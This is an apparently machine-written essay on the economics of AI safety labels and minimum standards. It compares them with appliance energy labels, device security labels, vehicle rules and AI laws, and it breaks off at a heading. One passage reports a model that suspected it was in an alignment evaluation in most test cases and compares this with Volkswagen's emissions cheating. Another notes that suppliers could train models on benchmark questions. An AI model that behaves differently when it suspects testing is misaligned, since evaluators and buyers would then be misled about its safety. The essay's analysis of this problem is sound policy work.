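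Suppose an ordinary AI system is worth $2,000 a month to a firm and costs $1,800 to supply. A safer one is worth $2,800 and costs $2,500. Half the suppliers sell each kind, and firms can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value of $2,400. At that price, suppliers of the safer version lose $100 a month on every customer, so they leave the market or stop spending on safety. Firms then realise that only ordinary systems are left and won't pay more than $2,000. The safer version would have created $300 of value a month per customer, compared with $200 for the ordinary one.

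Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The firms have a γ of 1, and outsiders suffer no harm. But an economist who saw that the firms paid nothing extra for products advertised as safer might calculate a γ of zero.

Buyers can judge many products by using them. A driver who expected 40 miles per gallon and gets 30 finds out after a few tanks of petrol and can buy another make next time. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality stays hidden even after use, and much of AI safety is hidden in this way. A firm that has gone two years without a break-in doesn't know whether its AI system resists attack or nobody attacked it. When a chatbot helps a fraudster, its other customers usually don't hear from the victims.

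In theory, the good suppliers could fix this by publishing their test results. Buyers would assume the worst about any supplier that didn't publish, so the next best would publish too, and so on. Evidence from housing suggests that buyers are not so suspicious. Petrov and Denny describe a study of Germany, where for years sellers could leave energy certificates out of property advertisements. When Germany made the certificates compulsory, sellers of inefficient homes cut their asking prices. They would have had little reason to do so if buyers had already assumed the worst about homes without a certificate.

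### What the EU's new energy label did

The European Union has required energy labels on refrigerators since 1995, with grades from A to G. As refrigerators improved, it added A+, A++ and A+++. Eventually so many models had one of these grades that shoppers could hardly tell them apart. On 1 March 2021 the EU returned to an A to G scale and made it so strict that no refrigerator earned an A at first. A refrigerator rated A+++ on the old scale could be rated anywhere from B to F on the new one.

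*How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) studied the change using sales data from Belgium, France, Germany and Poland. By December 2022, the average energy use of new refrigerators, adjusted for their size and features, had fallen by between 3.3 percent in France and 4.2 percent in Belgium.

The researchers warn that they cannot attribute the fall to the label, because stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day and the official method of measuring energy use changed too. To isolate the label's effect on shoppers, they simulated February 2021 sales as if the refrigerators had already carried the new grades. The effect was much smaller, although the simulation leaves out any improvements manufacturers made because of the label.

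| Country | γ, old label | γ, new label | Simulated change in energy use from the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.34 | 0.47 | −1.8% |
| France | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.7% |
| Germany | 0.55 | 0.60 | −2.2% |
| Poland | 0.82 | 0.79 | −1.9% |

Buyers in all four countries still undervalued electricity costs after the change. Only Belgium's γ changed by clearly more than the statistical error, and even that change may not have been caused by the label. Electricity prices rose sharply during the study, especially in Belgium, which could have made shoppers think about running costs.

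Shoppers also seem to pay for the letter itself. In Germany, a D refrigerator used an average of €201 less electricity over 15 years than an E, and buyers would pay €201 more for it. A C saved only €18 more than a D, yet buyers would pay another €138 for it, though the C models may have had other appealing features that the data don't record. An AI safety grade could have the same weakness, because one step up might prevent hundreds of errors and the next hardly any.

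### Costs, grades and badges

The information on a label can matter as much as whether there is a label at all. In *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, Newell and Siikamäki (2013) showed each of about 1,200 American homeowners one of 12 label designs and asked them to choose between hypothetical water heaters. The most useful information was how much money a model would save. Information about carbon emissions and energy use in physical units had smaller effects.

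Participants who saw the standard American label valued efficiency at about two-thirds of its worth, assuming future savings are discounted at 5 percent a year. But Newell and Siikamäki also measured participants' own discount rates, which were much higher on average. At those rates, the same participants valued efficiency at almost exactly its worth.

Adding the Energy Star badge or an EU-style letter grade made people value efficiency more. According to Resources' *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior*, a summary of the study, their choices were then about right if future savings are discounted at 5 percent, but they overvalued the savings by about 35 percent if their own discount rates are used. So whether the badge corrected a mistake or caused one depends on which discount rate is right.

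Those purchases were hypothetical, but *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) studied real ones at a large American retailer. When the government tightened the Energy Star requirement in 2008, 674 of the 1,483 refrigerator models in the retailer's records lost their badge. The refrigerators had not changed, so the change in their sales helps show how much buyers valued the badge.

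Houde's statistical model divides buyers into those who account for local electricity costs, those who look only at the badge, and those who ignore energy.

| Household income | Use electricity costs | Use only the badge | Use neither | What badge-only buyers would pay for the badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
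| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are on top of the average energy savings. Badge-only buyers may enjoy doing something for the environment, or they may assume that a refrigerator with a badge is better in other ways. In the second case, the badge misleads them. It may also discourage people from looking at the costs. When Houde simulated the same market without Energy Star, keeping manufacturers' behavior the same, consumers were a few dollars better off.

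This division of buyers depends heavily on the model. A simpler version, which treats all buyers alike, gives the badge an average value of only $30 to $57. Still, the division suggests why a badge can look successful in sales figures even when most buyers ignore it.

A figure in dollars can also mislead if it is an average. The yellow label on American appliances estimates running costs from national electricity prices and typical use, but the real cost of running the same air conditioner ranges from about $28 a year in Washington state to $316 in Florida. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014), 2,440 people made hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Half saw the standard label, and half saw one with figures for their own state.

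The local figures hardly changed how much people invested in efficiency overall, but they did change who invested. People chose more efficient models in states with high cooling costs and less efficient ones in states with low cooling costs. This cut the lifetime cost of an air conditioner by about $10 on average, and by $23 in the most expensive third of states. Most participants took the number on their label at face value and couldn't say afterwards whether it was based on national or state prices.

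Real shoppers may do better than people answering a survey. In the working-paper version of their refrigerator study, Houde and Myers find that buyers treat $1.00 of future electricity costs, at local prices, like 82 cents on the price tag. The standard label doesn't show local prices, so many buyers must have adjusted for them somehow. They may try harder because they are spending over $1,000 of their own money.

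An average would probably mislead AI buyers more than appliance buyers. Electricity prices and the weather are public, so a careful shopper can adjust the figure on an air conditioner's label. A firm cannot easily adjust a model's average error rate for its own work, because errors can cluster on unexpected inputs, as Kim and colleagues found. A label with separate figures for, say, drafting contracts and answering customers' questions would help more than a single overall score.

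### Building for the test

Labels also change what manufacturers make. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the energy efficiency of American refrigerators from 2003 to 2010 and found two clusters of models, one just meeting the legal minimum and the other just meeting the Energy Star requirement. Few models went much further. When the government announced a stricter requirement, usually a year ahead, manufacturers launched models that met it before it took effect. They could evidently have made more efficient refrigerators sooner, but buyers who look only for the label give them no reason to exceed its requirement.

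Manufacturers and shops also charged 1 to 6 percent more for refrigerators with the badge. Part of that higher price may be profit rather than the cost of making a better product, and the same may be true of safer AI.

Homes show the same clustering. Petrov and Denny report that after renovations, unusually many Irish homes only just qualify for their energy grade. The ratings can also be a poor guide to real energy use, partly because people tend to leave rooms cold in inefficient homes and heat them more in efficient ones.

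A refrigerator has to use less electricity in the test to earn an Energy Star label honestly, but an AI supplier could reach the required score by training its model on questions like those in the test, without fixing the model's other failures. Keeping the questions partly secret would make that harder.

Someone also has to check that labelled products meet the standard. For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers could get the label by sending the government a list of products that qualified. In 2010 a government audit found that the programme was too lenient, and Energy Star began to require independent testing. Manufacturers objected to the burden of testing.

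### Security labels for connected devices

Security labels for cameras, baby monitors and other connected devices are the closest precedent for an AI safety label. Shoppers can't tell how secure a device is before they buy it, and usually can't tell once they have it at home. Some of the harm from poor security also falls on people other than the buyer, since criminals have taken over thousands of badly protected cameras and routers and used them to attack websites.

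Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a labelling scheme with four levels in 2020. At the lowest level, a manufacturer has to meet basic requirements, such as providing software updates and not giving every device the same default password. The second level adds requirements for how the manufacturer designs and develops the product. At the third, a laboratory looks for common flaws in the software, and at the fourth, testers try to break in. The scheme is mostly voluntary, but Wi-Fi routers have to meet at least the lowest level.

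Buyers learn from these levels what precautions the manufacturer took and how hard someone looked for flaws. This is useful, but none of the levels gives the probability that someone will break into the device. Nobody knows that probability, and it would change as soon as attackers found a new method. Buyers therefore can't calculate the expected cost of a break-in, as drivers can calculate their fuel costs by multiplying fuel use by the price of petrol.

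The American equivalent, the Cyber Trust Mark, has not reached shops yet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules in 2024. UL Solutions, its original choice to run the programme, withdrew while the FCC's chairman was looking into the company's ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The FCC picked a replacement in April 2026. That August, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) noted that the organisations conditionally approved to assess products could not yet authorise use of the label. The commissioner now in charge hopes to see labelled products on sale by late 2027, according to DiMolfetta's *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (2026).

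The FCC has also proposed making manufacturers renew their certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) adds that the agency may check baby monitors, home cameras and products for children more often. Shoppers could scan a code on the label to see, for example, how long the manufacturer promises to provide security updates.

Even three years would be far too long for an AI label. Anthropic substantially changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 two months after releasing it, so a label from launch day would have been wrong from then on.

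Some evidence suggests that people would pay for better security if they could see it. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested this with real purchases by 180 people in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023). Participants paid significantly more for devices whose labels described better practices. They placed the most value on the manufacturer storing their data in a form that didn't identify them, and the least on a second login check, mainly because it is a nuisance.

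An earlier survey of 1,371 people by the same group also found that participants generally recognised which practices on a label were riskier, but did not always prefer the less risky device, sometimes because it would be harder to use. Designers of AI labels should expect buyers to react the same way to a safeguard that refuses too many requests. Both studies asked people to look at labels, which a busy shopper may not do. Most of the features on the labels protected the device's owner.

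### Grades and certificates for AI

AI already has several grades and certificates, but none gives a buyer the equivalent of litres per 100 kilometres.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closest. Its first full version, released in December 2024, sends a model thousands of requests in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified professional advice. Other AI models judge the answers. MLCommons keeps some of the requests secret so that suppliers can't train on them. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1 percent unacceptable answers. The lower grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system. A "Good" model, for example, gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference.

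That mostly measures whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. A firm can't use it to learn how often the model will get an invoice wrong. The grades are also relative, so they don't show the actual failure rate. One model could cause three times as many failures as another and have the same "Good" grade.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies rather than products in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts judge areas such as how each company assesses dangerous capabilities, plans for extreme risks and shares information. No company got more than a C+ in the 2025 editions. A customer who worries about catastrophes might reasonably prefer a supplier with a higher grade, but the grade covers every model the company sells, including any it is about to replace.

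ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has procedures for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. The auditor doesn't measure a model's reliability in the way that a fuel economy test measures a car's fuel use. Good procedures probably reduce failures, but a certified company can still sell an unreliable model.

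Labels of this kind can still change how people feel about AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But they didn't ask people to pay for the label. Someone who trusts a labelled system more may also check its answers less, so a label based on weak tests could leave them worse off than no label. The leak-proof guarantee in the earlier bidding experiment avoided this problem only because it was true by design.

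### Can a test measure safety?

Fuel economy is comparatively easy to measure. A laboratory runs the car on rollers and measures how much fuel it burns. The figure won't match every driver's mileage, but drivers can compare it with their own, and regulators can repeat the test, as they did with the Hyundais and Kias whose ratings turned out to be too high.

Road tests can even catch a car designed to cheat in the laboratory. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers had discovered the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

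For ordinary AI errors, testing can work nearly as well. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 10,000 representative questions. In 95 out of 100 such tests, a model with a true error rate of 1 percent will make about 80 to 120 mistakes, and one with a rate of 2 percent will make about 173 to 227, so the laboratory can easily tell them apart. The same test would be almost useless for the rare failures discussed earlier.

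The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation gives a model a chance to misbehave and checks whether it does. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will look too good, as Volkswagen's emissions results did because its diesel cars detected tests and polluted less during them.

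As in the earlier example, 20,000 scenarios without a failure would normally show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 6,700. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of the scenarios, only the other 800 are informative. They show only that the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is probably below about 1 in 270. Even this assumes that those 800 scenarios resemble real use, and they may be unrepresentative.

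The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model cheats, because a model can consider that it might be under test and still do what it would have done anyway. The suspicion would also distort the results less if the model were equally suspicious of real customers, because its good behaviour would carry over to them. But testers can't assume that either is true, and a label based on their results would need to make that clear.

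The obvious remedy is to check what the model does for real customers, much as a car can be tested on the road with measuring equipment on board. Suppliers can do this for some failures, but someone may have to read customers' conversations. Respondents in Zou's survey valued keeping human reviewers out more than any other privacy feature.

How well a label can work therefore depends on the kind of safety.

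| Kind of safety | What a test could measure | How to check the result in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | Errors per 10,000 answers, for each type of work | Customers mark a sample of their own answers |
| Staying within instructions | Forbidden actions per 10,000 tasks | Logs of what the system did, if someone examines them |
| Resistance to attack | Share of attempted attacks that succeed | Reported break-ins, though many go unnoticed |
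| Refusal to help with serious misuse | Share of dangerous requests that get useful help | Rarely possible, because misusers hide what they do |

Testing works best for wrong answers, but large firms could often measure the error rate themselves. A label would still help individuals and small firms, which use AI too little to measure it. Even large firms need a label for rare break-ins and misuse, but tests for these are the least reliable. Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour that a model can choose to change. A model that suspects it is being tested might take more care over a sum, but it can't get the sum right just because it suspects a test.

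### What a useful AI label would report

The evidence on energy labels suggests that a label should start with the buyer's own costs. It could report that the model makes 80 to 120 errors in every 10,000 answers to customer service questions, instead of giving the model a grade. It could also link to a calculator like the one behind a good appliance label. A firm that gets 20,000 answers a month and loses $5 on each error would see that errors will cost it $800 to $1,200 a month. The range is important because two models whose ranges overlap may be equally good.

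The label would also need:

- **The exact version and the date of the test.** The figures should lapse when the supplier makes a substantial change to the model or its filters.
- **The price of the safety.** Buyers should see how often the product refuses harmless requests and how much slower it is, or they may feel cheated by a drawback that they discover later.
- **Who did the testing.** An independent tester should choose the questions and keep some of them secret.
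- **Signs that the model suspected a test.** If it often did, the label should give results for the remaining cases separately, however few there are.
- **Failures since release.** The supplier should publish the number it knows about, along with roughly how many answers the model has given. A supplier that looks harder will find more, so the label should also describe how it looks.

Few shoppers would read all of this. A short version could show the cost of errors and link to the rest through a QR code, like the one planned for the Cyber Trust Mark. Professional buyers, journalists and insurers could use the details.

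Harm to outsiders needs a separate entry on the label. If a supplier combined this harm with ordinary errors in one score, better arithmetic could offset weak protection against fraud. But the calculator would show most customers a cost of zero for this entry.

Some refrigerator buyers in Houde's study would pay over $400 for the Energy Star label, beyond what they would pay for the energy savings, perhaps because they liked the idea of helping the environment. If some AI buyers feel the same way about protecting strangers, a safety badge might persuade them to pay more where the calculator can't. They would be relying entirely on the tests behind the badge, because their own experience would never show them whether it was deserved.

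## Minimum standards

A minimum standard bars products below a set level of quality from sale, whereas a label leaves the choice with the buyer. Standards are attractive where labels fail because they don't require shoppers to read, understand or believe a label. But they also stop people who had good reasons to buy the worse product from doing so.

### When a ban helps

The firm in the earlier worked example, which gets 20,000 answers a month, would save $1,000 a month with the safer version, but pay $600 more for it and lose $200 to slower answers. With a γ of 0.76, it will pay at most $560 extra, so it refuses. If the government banned the ordinary version, the firm would have to take the safer one and would end up $200 a month better off.

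A smaller firm gets only 2,000 answers a month, so the safer version saves it $100. If it still pays the extra $600 and loses the same $200 to slower answers, the ban costs it $700 a month. The ban then does more good than harm only if large firms outnumber small ones by more than 3.5 to 1. A small firm that had been gaining only $300 a month from the ordinary version would stop using AI instead and lose that $300.

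Whether the ban helps the small firm depends on how suppliers charge. An extra $600 for 20,000 answers is 3 cents an answer, and the hidden cost adds another cent. If both are proportional to use, the small firm pays $80 to save $100, so the ban helps it too. The ban would instead hurt firms that lose little from each error. A marketing agency that uses AI to brainstorm slogans might lose 50 cents from a bad answer rather than $5. With 20,000 answers a month, it would pay $800 to save $100.

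The ban's effect on a firm depends as much on why the firm refuses the safer version as on its size. Suppose the large firm has a γ of 1, but slower answers cost it $500 a month. It refuses the safer version, as it did with a γ of 0.76, but now the ban leaves it $100 a month worse off.

Allcott and Taubinsky found this problem with light bulbs, because a ban would have taken incandescents away from well-informed buyers who still preferred them. They concluded that ignorance and inattention did not appear to justify a ban, although a moderate subsidy for CFLs might be worthwhile. A subsidy would also let well-informed buyers keep their choice in the AI example. An offer of $50 a month would persuade the large firm with a γ of 0.76 to buy the safer AI without changing the small firm's decision.

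The case for a ban is stronger when errors also harm outsiders. If each error does $3 of damage to an outsider, moving the large firm to the safer version prevents another $600 of harm a month, and moving the small one prevents another $60. The ban is then worthwhile at the original flat price if there are more than four large firms for every five small ones. Charging firms $3 for each error would work better than a ban, because the small firm could pay the charge and keep the ordinary version, so a ban is most useful where nobody can collect such a charge.

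Many standards are less rigid than a ban. American fuel economy rules apply to the average of the vehicles that each manufacturer sells, so people who drive little can still buy a less efficient car. A law could require an AI supplier to keep its average error rate across all customers below 1.1 percent. The supplier could meet that limit by moving the large firm to the safer version and leaving the small firm on its current version. An average limit makes less sense for disasters, since one customer's safe system doesn't protect anybody from another customer's dangerous one.

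### EPA's two answers

In February 2026, EPA published an analysis of repealing all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. In the analysis, whether the standards are worth having depends on why buyers refuse to pay for efficiency. EPA modelled the years 2027 to 2055 with and without the standards. Without them, vehicles cost less to make and drivers need fewer chargers, but people spend more on fuel and repairs.

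The table gives the agency's estimates in billions of dollars, at a discount rate of 3 percent. Positive figures are gains from the repeal.

| Effect of the repeal | Counting lifetime fuel costs | Counting the first 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper vehicles | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Fewer chargers | 200 | 200 |
| Fuel, repairs, maintenance, insurance, congestion and noise | −1,430 | −460 |
| Energy security, refuelling time and value of driving | −40 | −40 |
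| Net effect | −180 | 790 |

Both columns assume the same vehicles, the same driving and the same fuel prices. They differ only because the second leaves out $970 billion of fuel costs that come after a vehicle's first two and a half years. The net effect, averaged over the 469 million new vehicles in the model, is a loss of about $380 per vehicle in the first column and a gain of about $1,680 in the second.

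EPA took the figure of 2.5 years from its model of the car market. Manufacturers had told the agency for years that buyers will pay for about two or three years of fuel savings, and drivers gave similar answers in surveys. EPA considered two explanations for such a low figure. Buyers may overlook the later savings by mistake, in which case standards benefit them, the repeal removes that benefit, and the full lifetime of savings should count. Or buyers may refuse efficient vehicles because they would have to give up something else, such as better acceleration. In that case, EPA reasoned, the loss of those other features cancels out the later savings, and only the first 2.5 years should count.

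The agency thought both explanations were probably partly true. It called the two results a "bounding exercise", in which the first overstates the cost of the repeal and the second understates it.

The car in the earlier example saves $600 in fuel over its lifetime, about $220 of it in the first 2.5 years. Suppose a standard makes a driver buy this car for an extra $400. If all the savings count, the driver gains $200. If only the first 2.5 years count, the driver loses about $180. The second figure is right only if the driver gives up other features worth the remaining $380.

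EPA didn't measure what drivers give up. Its model held vehicle performance constant, and the second scenario in effect set the hidden cost equal to any savings after 2.5 years. Allcott and Greenstone warned about this reasoning, which uses buyers' refusals themselves as the evidence of hidden costs.

The second scenario also fits badly with EPA's assumptions about heavy trucks. In the agency's model, truck operators can buy technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, because fuel is a major business expense and operators probably take it into account. Yet the second scenario counts only 2.5 years of fuel savings for trucks too. EPA acknowledges that a longer period would raise the value of the lost fuel savings for these vehicles.

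The first scenario has the opposite weakness, since it does not account for unmeasured drawbacks. Manufacturers would have met the 2024 standards largely by selling electric vehicles, and EPA notes that switching from petrol to electricity may bring hidden costs that its model misses. The $180 billion loss also depends on the discount rate and the oil price. At a discount rate of 7 percent it becomes a gain of $89 billion, because buyers save on the vehicle at once and pay for the extra fuel over many years. If oil costs $47 a barrel instead of the $91 in the main forecast, the repeal produces a gain of $250 billion, even with a 3 percent discount rate and lifetime fuel costs included.

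### The reply, and a study that measured the trade-off

Tsai, of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calls the low oil price "generous" and the 2.5-year cut-off "simply inaccurate". By 1 April, when he wrote, war with Iran had pushed oil to $106 a barrel. His main objection is that EPA has misread the research. He argues that standards help buyers because buyers are short-sighted, so their short-sightedness can't also be a reason to ignore the savings.

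Some details in his article are wrong. He writes that EPA ultimately relied on the study by Leard, Linn and Springel, which found a γ of 0.22, but the agency explicitly declined to favor any one study. He also lists climate damage among the costs that EPA counted, but the agency's tables omit it, even though it is the main external harm that the standards were meant to reduce. Including it would make the repeal look worse in every scenario.

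His main objection is still a good one, because Leard, Linn and Springel measured the trade-off that EPA assumed. They modelled the American market in 2022 under the actual standards and under the weaker standards of 2012. Horsepower was about 20 percent lower under the actual standards. They find that manufacturers achieved most of the improvement in fuel economy by reducing horsepower rather than by adding fuel-saving technology.

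Buyers disliked losing the power, but the fuel they saved was worth more. *Who has benefited the most from the tighter federal fuel economy*, the economists' summary of the study in Resources, puts the total gain to society at $83 billion for vehicles sold in 2022, with most of it going to consumers. Poorer households gained more than richer ones, even though the standards raised the price of used cars. Poorer buyers would pay for only about one year of fuel savings, so the standards gave them the most savings they would otherwise have passed up, and they cared less about horsepower. According to EPA's review of the research, the 2025 version of the study also found that standards raised consumer welfare.

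However, the result depends on the low γ. In the work with Zhou mentioned above, two of the three economists found a γ of 0.54 and a net private benefit of about zero. So even economists who agree that the hidden cost has to be measured, and who measure it, can't yet settle whether the standards helped buyers.

EPA repealed the standards on a separate legal ground. In the final rule, which took effect on 20 April 2026, it argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases in response to climate change. On that reading, EPA would have had to repeal the standards even if they had saved drivers a lot of money.

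### What happened to washing machines

Economists can also study what a standard did after it took effect. The most studied case is the American clothes washer. In January 2001, the Department of Energy issued a rule that it expected to make washers up to 35 percent more efficient. A major requirement of the rule took effect in 2004.

The new standards favoured washers that load from the front and use less water, and critics remember these machines for their smell. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Spinning Out of Control* reports that owners complained of mould, mildew and bad odours, and that some won class action lawsuits. *Measuring Energy Efficiency*, which examines washers and refrigerators from 2001 to 2011, also finds that design changes caused quality problems and that owners saved less than the department had projected.

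These are real hidden costs, but they don't show whether buyers lost overall. *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?* (Brucal and Roberts, 2019) used sales data from the same decade and found that prices fell while quality and consumer welfare rose, especially when standards became stricter. Much of the fall in prices came from manufacturers' new models undercutting their own older ones, rather than from competition between manufacturers.

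Their comparison with other appliances is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, Brucal and Roberts found the same undercutting among clothes dryers, whose standards did not change at the same time, but not among refrigerators or room air conditioners. This may have happened with dryers because manufacturers design and sell them to match their washers. But something other than the standard may also have been lowering washer and dryer prices.

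*The Hidden Cost of Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards* (Houde and Wekhof, 2026) separates a washer's energy efficiency from its other qualities. Overall quality rose between 2001 and 2011, mainly because the machines became more efficient. After the major change in the standard, quality in other respects fell or stayed the same, but the efficiency of new models quickly made up for this loss. These findings are less favourable than those of Brucal and Roberts, who also found improvements in convenience and space-saving. Both studies suggest that buyers as a group were better off, though some, such as owners of mouldy machines, may not have been.

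*Appliance Efficiency Standards and Price Discrimination* (2013) finds that washer prices dropped abruptly when new standards took effect. This is surprising, because removing the cheapest machines from the market should raise the average price. The paper's explanation is that manufacturers had been using cheap models to price discriminate.

Suppose a manufacturer with little competition makes a basic washer and an efficient one, each at a cost of $100, and has two customers. The first would pay $400 for the basic washer and $700 for the efficient one. The second would pay $350 and $450. The manufacturer earns most by selling the basic washer for $350 and the efficient one for $650. If the efficient one cost more, the first customer would buy the basic one instead. If the government bans the basic washer, the manufacturer earns most by selling the efficient one to both customers for $450.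 The first customer then pays $200 less for the same machine.

This is why Houde and Spurlock, in *Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards for Appliances*, add market power to the usual reasons for standards, such as energy prices that are too low and landlords who choose tenants' appliances. They also cite a lack of innovation, because a standard might encourage firms to innovate.

An AI supplier could use the same strategy by leaving a protection against attacks out of its cheapest plan, forcing firms that need it to buy the most expensive one. If the protection costs little to provide, requiring it in every plan could lower the price these firms pay for it. The requirement would then help firms with a γ of 1, which had no mistake to correct. If the protection costs a lot, for instance because people have to review the answers, the supplier would have to raise the price of its cheapest plan.

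### What AI laws require

Laws on AI safety can set minimum standards, which are requirements for the product, or they can instead make companies disclose their precautions and submit to audits.

| Law | Type | Main requirements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Product standard | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
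| EU AI Act, ban on sexual abuse images | Product standard | Safeguards that reliably prevent such images | 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and audit | Similar duties to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

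The EU's high-risk rules look most like an appliance standard. They cover AI for purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. The central requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is that these systems reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no number. Suppliers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks.

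A refrigerator maker can look up how much electricity its product may use, but the maker of a system that screens job applicants has to work out whether wrongly rejecting 5 percent of them is appropriate. The European Commission's *Recital 74* gives a little guidance, tying the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, with stricter controls where the possible harm is more severe or uncertain, but these tests don't set a numerical limit.

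The technical standards meant to fill in the Act's details were late, so the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay and slow progress in setting up national authorities as making compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

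The same amendment added something closer to a true minimum standard. It bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans general systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such material. Under the European Union rules, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If users find a way around the safeguards, the supplier has to respond. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before any of the high-risk rules.

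This also does not specify an acceptable failure rate. But a supplier with no working filter clearly falls below the minimum, and a regulator can show this by trying to produce the images.

The American state laws set no minimum safety level for models. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers of large advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California already has similar requirements. Its law focuses on catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

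Developers write these frameworks themselves. California requires them to follow what they publish and can penalize a company that promises to test for a danger but doesn't. This is similar to letting each car maker choose its own fuel economy standard and fining it for missing it. A cautious company may promise less to avoid violating its own framework.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits of large developers, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Audits should make false claims riskier. But without a required level of safety to check against, an auditor can mostly tell whether a company kept its promises, not whether its model is safe enough.

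### How quickly a standard would go stale

If these laws did contain numbers, the numbers would soon need replacing. Suppose lawmakers in 2024 had allowed errors in at most 2 percent of answers, the typical rate at the time, and the typical rate then halved every year. After three years it would be 0.25 percent, and the standard would ban only products that hardly anyone still wanted to buy. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its high-risk rules will start to apply more than three years later.

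Standards for resisting attacks can become outdated even if the technology stands still, because attackers keep inventing new tricks.

A rule that prescribes a particular safeguard also makes that safeguard harder to change. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 two months after releasing the model. If a law had required the original filter, people with ordinary health questions would have had to put up with it until lawmakers amended the law.

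Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, keeps appliance standards up to date by basing them on the most efficient product on the market. Regulators use that product to set a target, which the average efficiency of each manufacturer's sales must reach some years later. They don't have to guess what engineers can achieve, because a manufacturer is already selling it. An AI version could give suppliers a year to match the lowest error rate on a particular kind of work. It would need a test that suppliers couldn't train for. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since suppliers could otherwise lower their error rates by making their models refuse more often.

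The EU's references to the state of the art work similarly, though they don't name a product or set a deadline. The required level can rise without a new law, but a supplier can't be sure in advance whether a regulator will agree that its product is good enough.

### What the laws assume about buyers

A refrigerator standard makes the most sense if buyers overlook their own future electricity bills when they choose a model. None of the AI laws above depends on buyers making a similar mistake.

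The EU's rules for high-risk systems apply mostly where one party buys the AI and another suffers from its errors. For example, an employer chooses the system that screens applicants, but applicants can lose jobs because of its mistakes. Even an employer with a γ of 1 might buy an error-prone system, so the rules make sense as a response to split incentives. The duty to state a system's accuracy is a partial exception, because it also helps employers who want to avoid missing good candidates.

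The ban on sexual abuse images deals almost entirely with harm to people other than the buyer. A label would make things worse because offenders could use it to choose which product to buy.

The state laws address disasters that would mostly harm third parties, so the disclosures are more useful to insurers, courts and regulators than to customers. Insurers could use incident reports to set premiums, and courts could use a published framework to judge whether a developer was careless. Regulators need to know what companies can achieve before they can set a sensible minimum, so disclosure may be a step towards a standard as well as an alternative to one.

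The closest equivalent of a refrigerator standard would be a ban on office software whose AI makes too many mistakes in its customers' own accounts. To justify the ban as a benefit to those customers, a government would have to show that they neglect errors that they themselves pay for. Nobody has estimated γ for such firms. These firms can count their own errors and cancel within a month, so many that refuse the safer version may do so because errors cost them little, as with the marketing agency. The ban would leave those firms worse off.

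## Procurement rules

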